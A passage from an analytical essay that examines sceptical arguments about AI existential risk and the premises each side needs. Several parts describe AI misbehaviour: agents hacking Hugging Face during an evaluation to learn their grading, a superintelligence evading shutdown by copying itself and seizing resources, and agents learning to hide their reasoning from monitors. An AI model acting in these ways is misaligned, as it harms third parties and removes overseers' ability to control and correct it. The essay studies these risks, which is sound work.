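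Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. The arrival of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry about extinction and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. The second premise also assumes, as Richards and colleagues did in their magazine essay, that worry about extinction competes for attention with worry about AI's other harms. Worry about extinction might instead make people more interested in those harms.

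A defender of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has two good replies. First, although interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady, it might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction. Second, the defender can drop the general claim and point to particular choices. For instance, removing bias from training data would help with present harms but might do nothing about existential risk, so a regulator with staff for only one project has to choose which problem to work on.

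Even if both replies succeed, they are not evidence about the size of the risk. Fire drills take nurses away from patients, but that doesn't show that hospital fires are rare. To conclude that people should worry less about extinction, a sceptic also needs the premise that the neglected harms matter more than anything the worrying could prevent. This premise is hard to defend without already believing that the risk is small or that nobody can do much about it.

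### The Argument from Human Frailty

According to this argument, the danger comes from people. AI will do terrible harm only if people build it carelessly, believe the hype about it or misuse it, and society already has good reasons to guard against all of that. In a slightly shortened form, the argument is:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. Reducing the relevant frailties would therefore reduce the risk.
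3. Society has other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
4. Therefore there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which superintelligent AI takes over.

The implicit premise is that ordinary efforts against carelessness and malice will leave too little risk to justify separate work. But such efforts could reduce the risk without reducing it enough. Every drink-driving accident involves a drunk driver, and campaigns against drink-driving can prevent many accidents, but cars still need seat belts. Swoboda and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the premise. Humanity may get only one chance to deal with a superintelligence, and people may be unable to monitor one well. Leading experts also disagree so much about the danger that at least one camp must be badly wrong.

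They also question the first premise. Several groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still create something dangerous together. A defender of the premise can answer that failing to coordinate is itself a frailty. But if every disaster counts as frailty, the premise is trivially true and doesn't help us decide what to fix. To find out which frailties matter, we might then have to study the takeover scenarios that the conclusion sets aside.

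Swoboda and colleagues accept that tackling familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks, but find the larger conclusion unconvincing. A sceptic's best defence is probably to give up that conclusion. They could claim only that the next million dollars would do more good if spent on preventing carelessness and misuse than on studying takeover. That claim requires evidence about where money does the most good, but it doesn't depend on every risk involving human frailty.

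### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one." In a longer version of the argument, a superintelligence could kill everyone only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and failed to shut it down, and they could intervene at any of these steps. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from misuse.

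Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection, because a superintelligence could make money in financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and keep copies of itself on many computers. Their reply also depends on a premise, that superior intelligence is enough to do all this against human opposition. Grace's objections about allies, rights and tools apply to that premise.

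They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it implicitly assumes that people will recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and that they will cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Developers find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do. When a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined. Anthropic's recent delay shows that one company can stop at a checkpoint for a while, but the argument works only if every company stops.

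Another implicit premise is that people will use their ability to prevent a catastrophe. A sceptic who objects that developers can give AI systems compatible aims needs this premise to infer that the risk is small.

The best defence is that only one checkpoint has to work. If there are five, and each independently has a 50% chance of stopping the danger, all five fail only about 3% of the time. But checkpoints can depend on the same underlying fact, just as steps towards catastrophe can. If all five work only when people recognise the danger, and people have a 50% chance of missing it, all five fail at least half the time. The defence therefore needs some checkpoints that could work even if nobody noticed that a particular system was dangerous, such as a well-enforced ban on letting any AI system control weapons.

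### The argument from institutional pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a more developed argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs would still need clinical trials that take years. Such delays limit AI's effects outside the laboratory, unlike the shortage of computing power that might slow AI research itself. The "missing quadrant" is the corner of a chart for people who take both AI's potential and these bottlenecks seriously.

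To get from there to a low risk of catastrophe, an argument might go:

1. Human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in capability will. (Stated.)
2. That change will take decades. (Stated in earlier work.)
3. AI cannot cause a catastrophe until society has adopted it widely. (Implicit.)
4. Clear warning signs will appear before then. (Implicit here.)
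5. Given that much time and warning, institutions will do enough to prevent a catastrophe. (Implicit.)
6. Therefore the risk of catastrophe is low.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) supports line 2 with the example of electric generators. They took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. This example is decent evidence about the economy as a whole.

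Line 3 looks weakest, because a catastrophe might depend on the fastest user of AI rather than the average one. *ai is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. A group using AI to design a pathogen would not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to change their habits. The 2025 essay recommends defences such as screening purchases of materials for bioweapons. These defences may be good, but they support line 5 and don't make line 3 any less doubtful.

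The essay does defend line 3 for misaligned systems. It argues that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has performed well on less important ones. For example, if someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

This year's incidents weaken that defence. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. OpenAI was still testing the agents, and no customer had yet trusted them with anything. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and was too confident that companies would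 take basic precautions. The incident shows that an AI system can get round the gradual process of earning trust, but the harm was too small to show that AI could cause a catastrophe at that stage.

Line 5 is in tension with lines 1 and 2, because organisations that take decades to adopt a useful technology may also take decades to adopt defences against it. The argument works only if they protect themselves faster than they change how they work, or prepare in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing in advance, which they call resilience, partly because regulation tends to fall behind technology. But Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence today. They also want to remove some bottlenecks, for example by speeding up drug testing, so some sources of delay may not be permanent safeguards.

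### Do they conclude that the risk is low?

None of these works puts a low figure on the risk. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a view of the median outcome but no probabilities, on the grounds that nobody has a record of similar events or a precise enough model to base them on.

The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is really zero and that further research could settle the question. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, which was a good reason to keep measuring until later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Inferring that a speculative risk is unimportant requires the further premise that such risks deserve lower priority, which AI Futures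 Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against.

Narayanan comes closest to reassurance in the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares its title with the essay. Asked there how prepared society is for catastrophic risks, he answers, "We have work to do but we're on track." Since the Hugging Face incident, Kapoor and Narayanan have called for urgent action against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They are cautiously optimistic that control of AI systems can keep pace with capabilities, given the right investments and policies. Anyone who cites them for the view that the risk is low therefore also has to assume that companies and governments will make those investments.

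### The same premises on the other side

Arguments that the risk is high also depend on claims about how fast institutions react and whether warnings will appear. The table compares the premises each side usually needs.

| Question | To conclude that the risk is small | To conclude that it is large |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do institutions react to danger? | Fast enough, given the time and warning they will get | Too slowly, unless they change |
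| Will there be clear warning signs? | Yes, while the harm is still small | No, or people will fail to act on them |
| Does catastrophe have to wait for wide adoption? | Yes | No, because one laboratory or small group could be enough |

The two sides agree more about institutions than the table suggests. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that society can no longer reliably absorb the shock of new technologies, and that people find destructive uses more easily than constructive ones. They could accept that organisations change slowly and be more worried as a result, because harmful uses would arrive before protections were finished. Slow institutions can therefore be a reason to think the risk is small or a reason to think it is large, depending on whether institutions must change before the harm can occur.

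Writers who are alarmed about AI face a tension similar to the one in line 5. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that the pace of AI has caught governments "flat-footed", but also that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. These claims are compatible if governments can move much faster once they are frightened enough. A sceptic who thinks governments will respond in time relies on much the same premise, but expects them to become frightened without prompting.

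Warning signs divide the two sides more sharply. Consider two short arguments that start from the same events:

> AI agents misbehaved in 2026, and people found out before they did serious harm. Therefore people will stop dangerous AI in time.

> AI agents misbehaved in 2026. Therefore more capable agents will cause a catastrophe.

The first argument depends on the premise that dangerous behaviour will remain easy to notice as agents become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan defend a similar premise, which they call the continuity hypothesis. They point out that the behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They also report that many people in AI safety expect the opposite, because they think agents will learn to reason covertly. Those people can supply the second argument's missing premise by denying the first argument's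 premise.

Denying the premise defeats the first argument. Accepting it weakens the second argument but doesn't defeat it, because people might notice the danger and carry on anyway. The incidents can't show whether the premise is true, since nobody can count undiscovered ones. Details of several other incidents surfaced only in the weeks before Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay in September. A more informative test would be for companies to run agents with secret instructions to misbehave and measure what proportion their monitors catch as the agents become more capable. The sceptics' view would gain support if that proportion stayed steady, while a decline would support the people who expect concealment.

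The two sides would also need to agree in advance on what counts as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five levels. At level 1, signs appear only in research settings or controlled evaluations. Level 2 involves isolated incidents in real use or several consistent research findings. The Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation and ended with an attack on another company, so a sceptic could call it level 1 and an alarmed reader level 2. The two sides could agree on a rule for such cases more easily before the next incident than after it.
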